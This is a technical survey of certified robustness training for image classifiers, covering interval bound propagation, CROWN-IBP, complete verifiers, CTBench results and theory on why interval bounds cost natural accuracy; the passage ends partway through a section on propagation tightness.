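# Interval bound propagation and its successors SABR, TAPS and STAPS in certified training

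## Certified robustness and how it is measured

Certified training produces neural networks for which a program can prove that small changes to an input won't change the network's answer. Most current methods build on interval bound propagation (IBP), which passes a range of inputs through the network at once and trains on the worst outcome the range might contain. Networks trained with IBP are easy to verify but make many more mistakes on ordinary inputs than conventionally trained networks do. SABR, TAPS and STAPS, published in 2022 and 2023, recover some of the lost accuracy by applying IBP's arithmetic to a smaller region or to only part of the network.

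Research on certified robustness grew out of work on adversarial examples, which are inputs that a network misclassifies although a person would hardly notice how they differ from natural ones. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, point out that this happens even with images that the network classified correctly before the change. Early defences were heuristic, and many failed once an attacker adapted to them. According to *CTBENCH*, a benchmark of certified training (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025), these failures led researchers to seek proofs of robustness.

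### Robustness at a single input

Take a classifier that computes a score $f_i(x)$ for every class $i$ and predicts the class with the highest score. An image is a list of numbers, one for each pixel and colour channel. Suppose an attacker may change all of these numbers, each by at most ε, the perturbation radius. The inputs within the attacker's reach form the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε:

$$B_\varepsilon(x) = \{x' : |x'_j - x_j| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every coordinate } j\}$$

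The symbol ∞ means that a perturbation's size is its largest change to any single input value. The "ball" is a box with sides of length 2ε, centred on the original input.

Let $y$ be the true class. The margin of a wrong class $i$ is its score minus the true class's score, $m_i(x') = f_i(x') - f_y(x')$. The network is robust at $x$ if every margin stays below zero for every $x'$ in the ball. For example, if the true class scores 4.0 at $x$ and the runner-up scores 3.1, the runner-up's margin is −0.9, and the network is robust at $x$ only if no allowed perturbation raises that margin, or any other, to zero.

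Networks usually learn by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which depends on the scores only through the margins. Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Training*, the paper that introduced SABR, write it as

$$L(x', y) = \ln\Big(1 + \sum_{i \ne y} e^{\,m_i(x')}\Big)$$

The loss is close to zero when all margins are far below zero, and at least ln 2 (about 0.69) when any margin reaches zero. Certified training depends on the fact that the loss also increases with each margin, so replacing the margins with larger numbers gives a larger loss.

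To train for robustness, one minimises the worst-case loss instead of the loss at $x$ itself. Mądry and colleagues posed this as a min-max problem over the network's weights θ:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{x' \in B_\varepsilon(x)} L_\theta(x', y) \Big]$$

The inner maximum is the highest loss that any allowed perturbation can cause, and the outer minimum is taken over the network's weights to minimize the average of this loss over the data. A solution would guarantee that no perturbation within ε changes the predicted class of any input whose worst-case loss is below ln 2.

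### Why nobody computes the inner maximum

The obstacle is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. If every ReLU stayed in one of these two phases, the scores would be linear in the input, and finding the largest margin would be an ordinary linear programme. But a network with $n$ ReLUs has up to $2^n$ combinations of phases. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) worked on aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each. These networks are small by today's standards, but each has up to $2^{300}$, or about $10^{90}$, combinations.

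A better algorithm will probably not remove the difficulty in general. Katz and colleagues proved that checking a property of a ReLU network is NP-complete, so a method that was fast in every case would also give fast methods for a large class of problems that have no known ones. Their proof encodes 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses with three terms each. Each clause needs only one ReLU, because $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3)$ equals 1 if at least one of the three terms is 1, and 0 if none is. The theorem covers the worst case, and particular networks may be much easier to check, since Katz and colleagues found that their own solver could ignore many of the ReLUs in practice. Certified training is meant to produce such networks.

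### A value from below and a value from above

Since the exact maximum is out of reach, training has to use a substitute. One option is to search for a bad perturbation. Projected gradient descent (PGD) starts at a random point in the ball and repeats the step

$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi\big(x^{(k)} + \eta \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^{(k)}, y))\big)$$

The gradient gives the direction in which the loss rises along each coordinate. The attack moves every coordinate by η in that direction, and the projection Π then moves any coordinate that has left the ball back to its edge. Adversarial training runs this attack on each training input and updates the weights on the perturbed input it finds. That input lies in the ball, so its loss is at most the maximum over the ball.

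PGD can stop an unknown distance below the maximum loss. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of five test images from two datasets. The final losses were close together, with no outliers, and the researchers conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better. They also conceded that there might be isolated maxima with far higher loss that gradient methods rarely find, and even a thorough search that fails to find such maxima does not rule them out.

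Certified training approaches the maximum from the other side. Bound propagation computes, for each wrong class, a number $\bar m_i$ that the margin cannot exceed anywhere in the ball; IBP does it with interval arithmetic. Because the loss rises with every margin, inserting these upper bounds gives a value at or above the worst case:

$$L(x_{\text{PGD}}, y) \;\le\; \max_{x' \in B_\varepsilon(x)} L(x', y) \;\le\; \ln\Big(1 + \sum_{i \ne y} e^{\,\bar m_i}\Big)$$

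A training loss is called sound if it never falls below the worst-case loss. The expression on the right is sound, but it may be far higher than the worst-case loss because the bounds can allow scores that no input in the ball produces. Even exact bounds can overestimate the loss slightly, because two wrong classes may reach their largest margins at different perturbations, while the formula adds up both as if one perturbation caused them.

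### Verifiers

After training, a verifier takes the network, one input and ε, and tries to prove that all margins stay below zero. Ferrari, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound*, call a verifier sound if everything it proves is true, and complete if it can prove everything that is true. An incomplete verifier only computes upper bounds on the margins. If all the bounds are below zero, the proof succeeds. If any bound is above zero, the result is inconclusive, since the true margin may still be negative.

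Most of the slack comes from unstable ReLUs, those whose input can be negative or positive within the allowed perturbations. A stable ReLU is linear over the whole ball, so it adds no error. For an unstable ReLU with an input between $l$ and $u$, common verifiers substitute an upper line from $(l, 0)$ to $(u, u)$ and a lower line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) calls the area between these lines and the ReLU the relaxation error. With lines in place of ReLUs, a verifier can work backwards from the margin, layer by layer, until it has a linear bound in the input alone. The maximum of that bound over the ball is its value at the centre plus ε times the sum of the absolute coefficients.

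A toy case with one input shows where this fails and how to repair it. Let $x$ range over [−1, 1] and let the only margin be

$$m(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5) - 0.6$$

The margin's largest value is −0.1, at $x = 0.5$, so the network is robust. But both ReLUs are unstable, and even the best choice of lines gives an upper bound of 0.15, which is positive and so doesn't prove robustness. Splitting on the first ReLU gives two cases. Where $x$ is negative, both ReLUs output zero and the margin is −0.6. Where $x$ is zero or more, the first ReLU outputs $x$ exactly, and a lower line of slope 0.5 for the other ReLU gives an upper bound of −0.1. The two cases cover every $x$ and both bounds are negative, which proves that the network is robust.

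Branch and bound starts by bounding the margins. If the bounds are inconclusive, it picks an unstable ReLU, splits the problem into one part where that ReLU is active and one where it is inactive, and bounds each part again. It repeats this until every part has a proof or some part contains a real counterexample. In the worst case it has to split all the unstable ReLUs, so its running time is still exponential. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu et al., 2019) established this approach for neural networks.

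Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) observed in *Fast and Complete* that a verifier can remain incomplete even after splitting every ReLU. Some combinations of active and inactive ReLUs occur for no input, and a bounding method that ignores the constraints from earlier splits cannot detect that these combinations are impossible. Linear programming solvers handle these constraints but are slow. In *Beta-CROWN*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) built them into fast bound propagation through additional parameters, which the verifier tunes by gradient ascent.

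Two complete verifiers matter most for the rest of this report. MN-BaB, by Ferrari and colleagues, adds constraints that tie several ReLUs together, so it needs fewer splits. α,β-CROWN combines the method of Wang and colleagues with tunable slopes for the lower lines and runs on graphics processors. It placed first of 13 tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, according to the report of that name by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026). The same report notes that many verification algorithms assume exact real numbers, whereas networks run in finite-precision arithmetic, so a proof can fail to hold for the network as run when a margin is extremely close to zero.

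### Three accuracies and one that nobody can measure

Natural accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that the network classifies correctly. Adversarial accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under the attacks that the experimenters tried. Certified accuracy is the share for which a verifier proves the correct class for every perturbation within ε. Behind these lies the true robust accuracy, the share of test inputs at which the network really is robust, and it fits between two of them:

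certified ≤ true robust ≤ adversarial ≤ natural

Certified accuracy cannot exceed true robust accuracy because a sound verifier certifies an input only if the network is robust there. Inputs that it cannot certify, including those on which it runs out of time, count as failures even if they are robust. Robust accuracy, in turn, cannot exceed accuracy under the attacks tried, because a robust input survives every attack within ε. It also cannot exceed standard accuracy, because the ε-ball includes the unperturbed input, which the network must classify correctly to be robust.

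A network's true robust accuracy lies between its certified and adversarial accuracy. For one CIFAR-10 network trained with SABR at ε = 2/255, Mao and colleagues certified 63.61% of the test inputs with MN-BaB, while 65.56% withstood attack, so the true figure is known to within two points. On the same network, plain interval arithmetic certified only 12.12%, and CROWN-IBP, an incomplete verifier that also uses linear bounds, certified 44.79%. Certified accuracy therefore depends on the verifier and its time limit as well as the network. The choice among strong verifiers seems to matter little. Mao and colleagues compared MN-BaB with OVAL, another branch-and-bound verifier, on CIFAR-10 at this radius, and their results differed on 15 of 10,000 inputs.

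### The usual test cases

Nearly all comparisons use three image datasets, with pixel values scaled to between 0 and 1. The last column gives the natural accuracy that Mao and colleagues report for training with no attempt at robustness.

| Dataset | Images | Usual ε | Natural accuracy, ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits, 10 classes | 0.1 and 0.3 | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-10 | colour photographs, 32 × 32 pixels, 10 classes | 2/255 and 8/255 | 91.27% |
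| TinyImageNet | colour photographs, 64 × 64 pixels, 200 classes | 1/255 | 47.96% |

Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a radius of 2/255 lets each value change by up to two steps. On CIFAR-10, 2/255 counts as a small radius and 8/255 as a moderate one. The MNIST radii are much larger, up to 30% of the range from black to white, which is feasible because the digits are simple. The standard network is CNN7, which has seven convolutional and linear layers, with batch normalisation (a rescaling of each layer's values) and a ReLU after all but the last. It has more than 10 million parameters, which is modest for an image classifier but large for a complete verifier to handle.

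A certificate covers only the ball of the chosen radius around one input. A proof for ε = 2/255 does not establish robustness at 3/255, or to rotation, cropping or noticeable brightening, which usually move an image far outside the ball. Mao and colleagues found that networks trained for robustness were less resilient than ordinary ones on test images with altered brightness or contrast. Certified accuracy on a test set estimates how often a proof will succeed on similar data, but it guarantees nothing about a new image, so each new input needs its own run of the verifier. Without a label for that input, the run can show only that the prediction is constant across the ball, not that it is correct.

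### Why attacks alone do not suffice

Training against PGD without using bounds can produce a network that resists attacks but is hard to certify. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the PGD-trained CNN7 in CTBench has a natural accuracy of 88.67%, less than three points below ordinary training, and an adversarial accuracy of 72.41%. Both figures are higher than those of any certified-training method in the benchmark. But Mao and colleagues tried to certify the network on the first ten test inputs, with 1,000 seconds for each, and could not certify any of them.

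If the ten inputs are typical, ten failures in a row are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a success rate of up to about 26%, so the benchmark's "approximately zero" is an extrapolation. Running all 10,000 test inputs to the same limit could take 116 days on one machine. The failures also do not show that the network is fragile. It may well be robust at most of the inputs that survive attack, but nobody can tell which ones, so users who need a guarantee do not have one.

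Ferrari and colleagues explain that branch and bound works well when few ReLUs are unstable, because each split then simplifies the problem considerably. In a large network that was not trained to be verifiable, many ReLUs are unstable and a single split barely tightens the bounds, so the number of cases grows too quickly for the verifier to finish the proof. For a network's robustness to be provable, training has to produce weights that give tight bounds, so the loss has to include the bounds in some form.

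## Training with interval bound propagation

IBP takes the least computation of any way to put bounds into the loss. It encloses each layer's values in a box, with one interval per coordinate, and computes the next layer's box from it until it reaches the margins. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) put the computation at about two ordinary passes through the network. On a small MNIST network, an epoch (one pass over the training data) took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 with IBP and 8.5 with PGD training. An older certified method based on linear bounds took two minutes per epoch.

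### Passing a box through the layers

A box has a centre $c$ and a radius $\delta$, both vectors, and its coordinate $j$ runs from $c_j - \delta_j$ to $c_j + \delta_j$. The first box is the ball around the input, with $c = x$ and every $\delta_j = \varepsilon$. A linear layer with weights $W$ and offsets $b$ turns a box into one with

$$c' = Wc + b, \qquad \delta' = |W|\,\delta$$

where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. The centre passes through like an ordinary input. The radius needs absolute values because each coordinate can deviate in either direction: an output is largest when the coordinates with positive weights sit at their upper ends and those with negative weights at their lower ends. Convolutions are linear, and so is batch normalisation once its statistics are fixed, so this rule covers them too.

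A ReLU never falls when its input rises, so applying it to the two ends of each interval is enough:

$$l' = \mathrm{ReLU}(c - \delta), \qquad u' = \mathrm{ReLU}(c + \delta)$$

The new centre is $(u' + l')/2$ and the new radius $(u' - l')/2$.

Both rules give exact bounds for each coordinate, given the incoming box. The error arises because the new box contains every combination of the coordinates' values, including combinations that no input produces.

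### From bounds to a loss

The simplest way to bound a margin is to subtract the lowest possible score of the true class from the highest possible score of the wrong one. This bound is loose when both scores depend on the same hidden unit. Suppose a unit $z$ lies between 1 and 2, the true class scores $3z$ and the wrong class scores $2z$. The margin is $2z - 3z = -z$, which is at most −1. Bounded separately, the wrong class scores at most 4 and the true class at least 3, which gives an upper bound of 1 on the margin.

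Gowal and colleagues therefore merge the subtraction into the last linear layer. If $w_i$ and $b_i$ are the last layer's weights and offset for class $i$, and $c$ and $\delta$ describe the box of the last hidden layer, the bound is

$$\bar m_i = (w_i - w_y)^\top c + |w_i - w_y|^\top \delta + b_i - b_y$$

On a small MNIST network at ε = 0.4, this step alone lowered the average verified error by 3.88 points when they trained with a softplus loss. Larger networks gained less. Replacing the true margins in the cross-entropy with these bounds gives the IBP loss, $L_{\text{IBP}}$. This loss is sound, by induction over the layers. The first box contains every input in the ball, and if a box contains every value that one layer can take, the two rules produce a box that contains every value of the next. Therefore $\bar m_i$ is at least as large as the margin of class $i$ at any allowed perturbation,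 so $L_{\text{IBP}}$ is never below the worst-case loss. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, credit the inequality to Wong and Kolter, who used it in 2018 with linear bounds.

An IBP loss below ln 2 is therefore a certificate. The bounds are also differentiable in the weights almost everywhere, so ordinary gradient descent can tighten them during training.

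### A robust network that IBP cannot certify

Take a network with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between −1 and 1. Its first hidden layer computes

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$$

and its only margin is

$$m = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1/2) - 2.8$$

The input box has centre (0, 0) and radius (1, 1). After the first linear layer, both coordinates have centre 0 and radius 2, and the ReLU cuts each interval to [0, 2]. The second linear layer then gives [0, 4] for $h_1 + h_2$ and [0, 1] for $h_1/2$, and the second ReLU leaves both unchanged. The largest margin in the last box is 4 − 0 − 2.8 = 1.2.

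| Quantity | IBP interval | True range |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$ | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |
| $h_1$ and $h_2$ | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| $h_1 + h_2$ | [0, 4] | [0, 2] |
| $h_1/2$ | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| margin | [−3.8, 1.2] | [−2.8, −0.8] |

The true maximum is −0.8, at the input (1, −1), where $h_1 = 0$ and $h_2 = 2$. The network is robust, but the IBP bound is positive, so IBP cannot prove this.

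The boxes omit two dependencies. In the first hidden layer, $h_1$ reaches 2 only at (1, 1) and $h_2$ reaches 2 only at (1, −1). The reachable pairs form a triangle in which $h_1 + h_2 \le 2$, but the box is the whole square, including the unreachable corner (2, 2). In the second layer, both terms of the margin depend on $h_1$. The first term can equal 4 only if $h_1 = 2$, and the second term is then 1. The bound of 1.2 instead combines a first term of 4 with a second term of 0.

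The two errors are equal, each adding 1.0 to the bound. If we start from the square box for $h_1$ and $h_2$ but compute the rest exactly, the margin is $h_1/2 + h_2 - 2.8$, with a maximum of 0.2. Fixing only the first error would be enough to certify the network, because $h_1 + h_2 \le 2$ brings the bound down to −0.8, but fixing only the second would not.

The loss is 0.06 at the unperturbed input (0, 0) and 0.37 at the worst perturbation, but the IBP loss is 1.46. Most of the IBP loss that training would try to reduce is therefore an artefact of the boxes. Weights that shrink this artefact may classify worse, and the resulting drop in accuracy is called over-regularisation. The problem grows with depth because each further layer starts from a box that is already too large.

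### The training recipe

In 2018, Mirman, Gehr and Vechev trained networks on such boxes with a system called DiffAI, short for differentiable abstract interpretation. Abstract interpretation is a program analysis technique that runs a program on sets of values instead of single ones. *A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks* (2019) presents a later version that could train ResNet-34, a far larger network than the first provable defences could handle.

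Gowal and colleagues found that simply minimising the interval loss gave unstable results. They switched to the cross-entropy loss above, merged the last layer, and introduced two schedules. The first of these governs the mix of natural and verified loss:

$$L = \kappa\, L(x, y) + (1 - \kappa)\, L_{\text{IBP}}$$

The weight κ starts at 1, which is ordinary training, and falls linearly to a final value of 0 or 0.5, whichever works better. With κ above zero, the mixture is not guaranteed to be sound. In the example network, κ = 0.8 gives a loss of 0.34, slightly below the true worst case of 0.37. The choice of final κ also trades natural accuracy against certified accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues trained IBP networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, ending at 0.5 instead of 0 raised natural accuracy from 41.57% to 50.99% and lowered certified accuracy from 29.19% to 27.32%.

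The second schedule gradually raises the perturbation radius ε from zero to its target. At the full radius, the boxes are so wide early in training that the verified loss gives almost no useful signal for updating the weights. Starting with a small ε keeps the boxes narrower while the weights adapt. Without this schedule, none of the networks that Gowal and colleagues trained on MNIST at ε = 0.4 got above 11.35% accuracy. Exactly that share of the test digits are ones, so the best of these networks probably classified every image as a 1.

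The schedules made training long. On CIFAR-10, Gowal and colleagues trained for 3,200 epochs and increased ε over half of the 100,000 training steps. They also set the training radius 10% above the test radius, because training with a somewhat larger radius generalised better.

Training with this recipe makes the network's interval bounds nearly as good as exact ones, at least at larger radii. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, intervals certified 31.56% of test images, and a mixed-integer solver, which is exact if it finishes in time, certified 32.04%. At 2/255 the figures were 44.12% and 50.02%, so intervals missed a good number of robust inputs. Zhang and colleagues later learned from Gowal's team that the 8/255 network had needed an additional PGD loss. Without that loss, certified accuracy was lower but the two results were still close, at 26.48% with intervals and 27.09% with the solver.

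IBP training adapts a network to interval bounds specifically. Zhang and colleagues trained a four-layer network with IBP on MNIST at ε = 0.3 and certified 89.32% of test images with intervals. On the same network, they certified only 34.74% with CROWN, which uses linear bounds and is usually much tighter. Linear bounds can be looser than intervals because a lower line of slope 1 allows negative outputs from an unstable ReLU, which the interval rule excludes.

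### Better starting weights and shorter schedules

Two problems explain much of the need for long schedules, according to Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*. One is that the boxes explode before training has begun. Let $\Delta_i$ be the width of an interval in layer $i$ before the ReLU, and $n_i$ the number of inputs to each unit in that layer. With random weights symmetric around zero, a ReLU halves the expected width, so

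$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta_i] = \frac{n_i}{2}\, \mathbb{E}|W_i|\; \mathbb{E}[\Delta_{i-1}]$$

Xavier initialisation, a common default for the starting weights, makes the factor $\tfrac14\sqrt{n_i}$, so a layer with 32,768 inputs per unit makes the intervals about 45 times wider. Such defaults suit ordinary signals, whose positive and negative terms largely cancel, but interval widths are never negative, so they need much smaller weights. Shi and colleagues draw the weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sqrt{2\pi}/n_i$, which makes the factor exactly 1.

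IBP also pushes too many ReLUs into the inactive state. A ReLU whose input is negative throughout the box outputs exactly zero, so its output interval has zero width, and training can easily tighten the bounds this way. But an inactive unit contributes nothing to the classification and passes back no gradient. Shi and colleagues counter this with batch normalisation after every layer, whereas earlier work had used it in only some layers or not at all. It moves the intervals towards zero before a learned rescaling, so fewer of them end up entirely negative. The normalisation statistics come from the unperturbed inputs.

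They also add two penalties while ε is growing. The first applies to any layer whose average interval width exceeds the input's by more than a set factor. With $m$ hidden layers, a tolerance $t$ between 0 and 1, and averages over the current batch, it is

$$\frac{1}{t\,m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(t - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\Delta_0]}{\mathbb{E}[\Delta_i]}\Big)$$

The second penalty compares how much the active and inactive units of each layer contribute to the mean and variance of the interval centres. It applies when the ratio for either the mean or the variance falls outside the range from $t$ to $1/t$. The weight of both penalties falls to zero as ε reaches its target, leaving only the IBP loss.

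Shi and colleagues measured the parts separately with CNN7 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. They trained for 160 epochs, certified with interval bounds and averaged five runs.

| Configuration | Natural accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No batch normalisation | 42.92% | 30.57% |
| Batch normalisation after every layer | 46.20% | 32.99% |
| The same, plus new starting weights | 45.41% | 32.37% |
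| The same, plus both penalties but not the new weights | 47.55% | 33.66% |
| All three changes | 48.28% | 34.42% |

Batch normalisation accounts for the largest part of the gain. The new starting weights do not help on their own and add less than a point of certified accuracy when used with the penalties. Shi and colleagues suggest that the new weights reduce output variance, which may hurt early training, when ε is small and the task is close to ordinary classification. The whole run takes under three hours on one graphics processor and uses about a twentieth of the computation of an earlier 2,000-epoch schedule.

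Later IBP-based methods, including SABR, TAPS and STAPS, adopted these changes, but the batch normalisation is easy to implement incorrectly. Mao and colleagues found implementations that used different statistics for the natural and robust losses within a single training step, so the two losses were in effect computed on slightly different networks. CTBench sets the statistics once per batch.

### CROWN-IBP

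Zhang and colleagues developed CROWN-IBP to tighten the loose early bounds. It first runs IBP forwards to get an interval for every hidden unit. It then bounds the margins with the backward pass that verifiers use, choosing the lines for each unstable ReLU from its interval. This keeps many of the dependencies that boxes lose.

Full CROWN also runs such a backward pass for every hidden unit, which is far too slow for training a large network. CROWN-IBP runs it only for the margins, but the amount of computation still grows with the number of classes. Loss fusion, a later refinement, removes this dependence by bounding the loss directly, which makes the method usable on TinyImageNet's 200 classes.

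The training loss uses a weighted average of the two bounds on each margin:

$$\bar m_i = (1 - \beta)\, \bar m_i^{\,\text{IBP}} + \beta\, \bar m_i^{\,\text{CROWN-IBP}}$$

An average of two valid upper bounds is also valid, so the verified loss remains sound. Usually β falls from 1 to 0 as ε grows, and training ends with plain IBP. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that linear bounds restrict the weights too much at large radii. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, they kept β at 1 throughout and reached 53.97% certified accuracy, compared with 44.81% for their best IBP network. At 8/255, CROWN-IBP reached 33.06% and IBP 29.19%. Much of this advantage came from IBP training being weak at the time. In CTBench, where both methods use the improvements of Shi and colleagues, CROWN-IBP leads by about one percentage point at 2/255 and trails at 8/255.

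### The price in natural accuracy

Even the improved version of IBP greatly reduces accuracy on unperturbed inputs. The figures below are Mao and colleagues' results for CNN7, with certified accuracy measured using MN-BaB.

| Dataset and ε | Natural accuracy, ordinary training | Natural accuracy, IBP | Certified accuracy, IBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.50% | 98.87% | 98.26% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.50% | 98.54% | 93.80% |
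| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 91.27% | 67.49% | 55.99% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 91.27% | 48.51% | 35.28% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 47.96% | 26.77% | 19.82% |

On MNIST, the loss in natural accuracy is under one point. On CIFAR-10, it is 24 points at the small radius and 43 at the moderate one, where the network misclassifies more than half of the unperturbed images. On TinyImageNet, it is 21 points, almost half of the accuracy that ordinary training achieves. The relative loss was larger when Gowal and colleagues trained on ImageNet, with 1,000 classes and images reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. At a radius of 1/255, natural accuracy fell from 51.16% to 15.96%, and they could certify 6.13% of the images.

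Part of the gap depends on the choice of settings. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) point out in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that CTBench tunes for certified accuracy alone. They include κ in a wider search for other trade-offs.

Most of the penalty probably comes from training on interval bounds, and only a small part from robustness itself. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the PGD-trained network in CTBench has an adversarial accuracy of 35.93%, almost the same as the IBP network's 35.48%, but its natural accuracy is 78.71%, 30 points higher than the IBP network's. The comparison isn't exact, since Mao and colleagues used different attacks on the two networks and the PGD network's true robust accuracy may be lower than its adversarial accuracy.

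## Theory: why interval bounds cost accuracy

Training on a loose bound lowers accuracy only if the weights that tighten the bound also make the network classify worse. An explanation of the lost accuracy therefore needs to show both how loose interval bounds are and what a network loses when training tightens them. Researchers have proved much more about the first than about the second.

### How boxes grow

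If every coordinate of a box has the same radius, a linear layer multiplies that radius, for each output, by the ℓ1 norm of the output's weight row, which is the sum of the absolute weights. Müller and colleagues use this norm as the layer's growth rate. They put it between 10 and 100 for most layers, a range that describes networks from ordinary adversarial training better than those from certified training. In their CNN7 networks for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the average growth rate is in that range for six of seven layers after PGD training, four after IBP training and two after SABR training.

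Multiplying the seven averages of the PGD network gives a factor of about 350 million. This is only a rough guide because it ignores the ReLUs, which shrink the boxes again. IBP training lowers the norms mainly in the early layers. The first layer's average is 0.64 after IBP training and 4.56 after PGD training. In the last layer, however, the IBP network has the larger norm, 97.2 compared with 40.1. Large norms in a late layer matter less if many of the units feeding into it are inactive, because an inactive unit's interval has zero width.

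How much a ReLU shrinks a box depends on where the box lies. For an interval with centre $c$ and radius $\delta$, the output radius is

$$\delta' = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } c \le -\delta \\ (c+\delta)/2 & \text{if } -\delta < c < \delta \\ \delta & \text{if } c \ge \delta \end{cases}$$

Very small boxes almost never contain zero, so active ReLUs keep their radius, inactive ones lose it, and the average growth rate equals the share of active ReLUs. Very large boxes nearly all contain zero, and the rate approaches one half. Shi and colleagues assumed that centres are distributed symmetrically around zero, which would make the rate one half at every size. In trained networks, however, more centres are negative than positive. At unperturbed inputs, 63.5% of the ReLUs in the PGD network and 73.8% of those in the IBP network are inactive.

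For such networks, Müller and colleagues proved that the average output radius grows faster than linearly with the input radius. Their proof differentiates the average twice. With $p$ the probability density of the centres,

$$\frac{d}{d\delta}\,\mathbb{E}[\delta'] = P(c > \delta) + \tfrac12 P(-\delta < c < \delta), \qquad \frac{d^2}{d\delta^2}\,\mathbb{E}[\delta'] = \tfrac12\big(p(-\delta) - p(\delta)\big)$$

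The theorem assumes that a negative centre is always more likely than the positive centre of the same size. The second derivative is then positive, so the curve bends upwards. Müller and colleagues illustrate this with centres drawn from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 0.5. Raising the input radius from 0.1 to 1 then increases the average output radius more than 40-fold.

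The theorem covers one ReLU layer and an average over inputs. Müller and colleagues extend it to a whole network by multiplying the layers' growth rates, an estimate that is plausible but unproven, and they check it by measurement. In a PGD-trained network, the interval loss rose only slightly faster than linearly as they enlarged the box. Most of that network's ReLUs are unstable, so their growth rate is already near one half. In networks trained with IBP or SABR, the loss rose roughly exponentially. Shrinking the input box to a tenth of its radius in a certifiably trained network should therefore make the output box much less than a tenth as wide, which is why SABR uses small boxes.

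Interval bounds can affect accuracy through the training loss. The IBP bound on a margin is the margin at the centre of the box plus a radius. With $n$ classes, if the largest of these bounds is positive, the IBP loss exceeds it by at most $\ln n$, or 2.3 for ten classes. Training can therefore reduce the loss by classifying the centre better or by shrinking the radius. Müller and colleagues argue that these aims conflict, because a locally robust network has to ignore fine detail that helps to tell classes apart. If so, the wider the box, the more training favours shrinking the radius over classifying correctly. However, they take the argument for this conflict from earlier research, and they prove only that the boxes grow.

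### Propagation tightness

An output box can be wide because the network's outputs vary a lot or because IBP has added combinations of values that no input produces. In *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) separate the two causes by measuring propagation tightness, which is the width of the smallest box that contains all true outputs divided by the width of the IBP box. A tightness of 1 means that IBP adds no extra width.

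The smallest box is intractable for a ReLU network but easy to compute for a linear one, that is, a network of several weight matrices with no ReLUs between them. Such a network computes a single matrix product, so the exact rule for one linear layer applies to the product as a whole. IBP applies the rule to each layer separately. For an input radius ε, the two output radii are

$$\delta^{\text{best}} = \big|W_L \cdots W_1\big|\,\varepsilon, \qquad \delta^{\text{IBP}} = |W_L| \cdots |W_1|\,\varepsilon$$

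They differ only in when the absolute values are taken. Positive and negative terms can cancel in the product, but IBP removes the signs first. Suppose the first layer computes $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$, and the second adds the two. The result is $2x_1$, which lies between −2 and 2 when both inputs lie between −1 and 1. IBP gives [−4, 4] because it counts both paths from $x_2$ to the output, even though they cancel. The tightness is therefore 0.5.

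In a two-layer linear network, the tightness is therefore exactly 1 only if all paths from a given input to a given output have the same sign. This severely restricts how the outputs can depend on the inputs. Suppose there are two inputs and two outputs, and no weight is zero. Four paths connect them through any one hidden unit, and the product of the four path weights is a square, so it is positive. Each path has the same sign as the overall effect of its input on its output, so the product of the four overall effects is also positive. If two outputs respond in the same direction to one input, they must therefore do so for every input, and likewise if they respond in opposite directions. For example, one class's score can't rise with two pixels while another's rises with the first pixel and falls with the second. With ten inputs and ten outputs, only 19 of the 100 effects can have their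 signs chosen freely.

This result comes closest to explaining the lost accuracy, because it identifies something useful that a network must lose for its bounds to be exact. The proof covers only linear networks with exact bounds. A ReLU network is linear within any region where the same units stay active, so the restriction applies within each such region, but the network can use different units in different regions.

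### Width, depth and training

Untrained networks are far from tight. With independent normal weights centred on zero and $n$ hidden units, the ratio of the expected widths in a two-layer linear network is

$$T(n) = \frac{\sqrt{\pi}\;\Gamma\big(\tfrac{n+1}{2}\big)}{n\;\Gamma\big(\tfrac{n}{2}\big)} \approx \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2n}}$$

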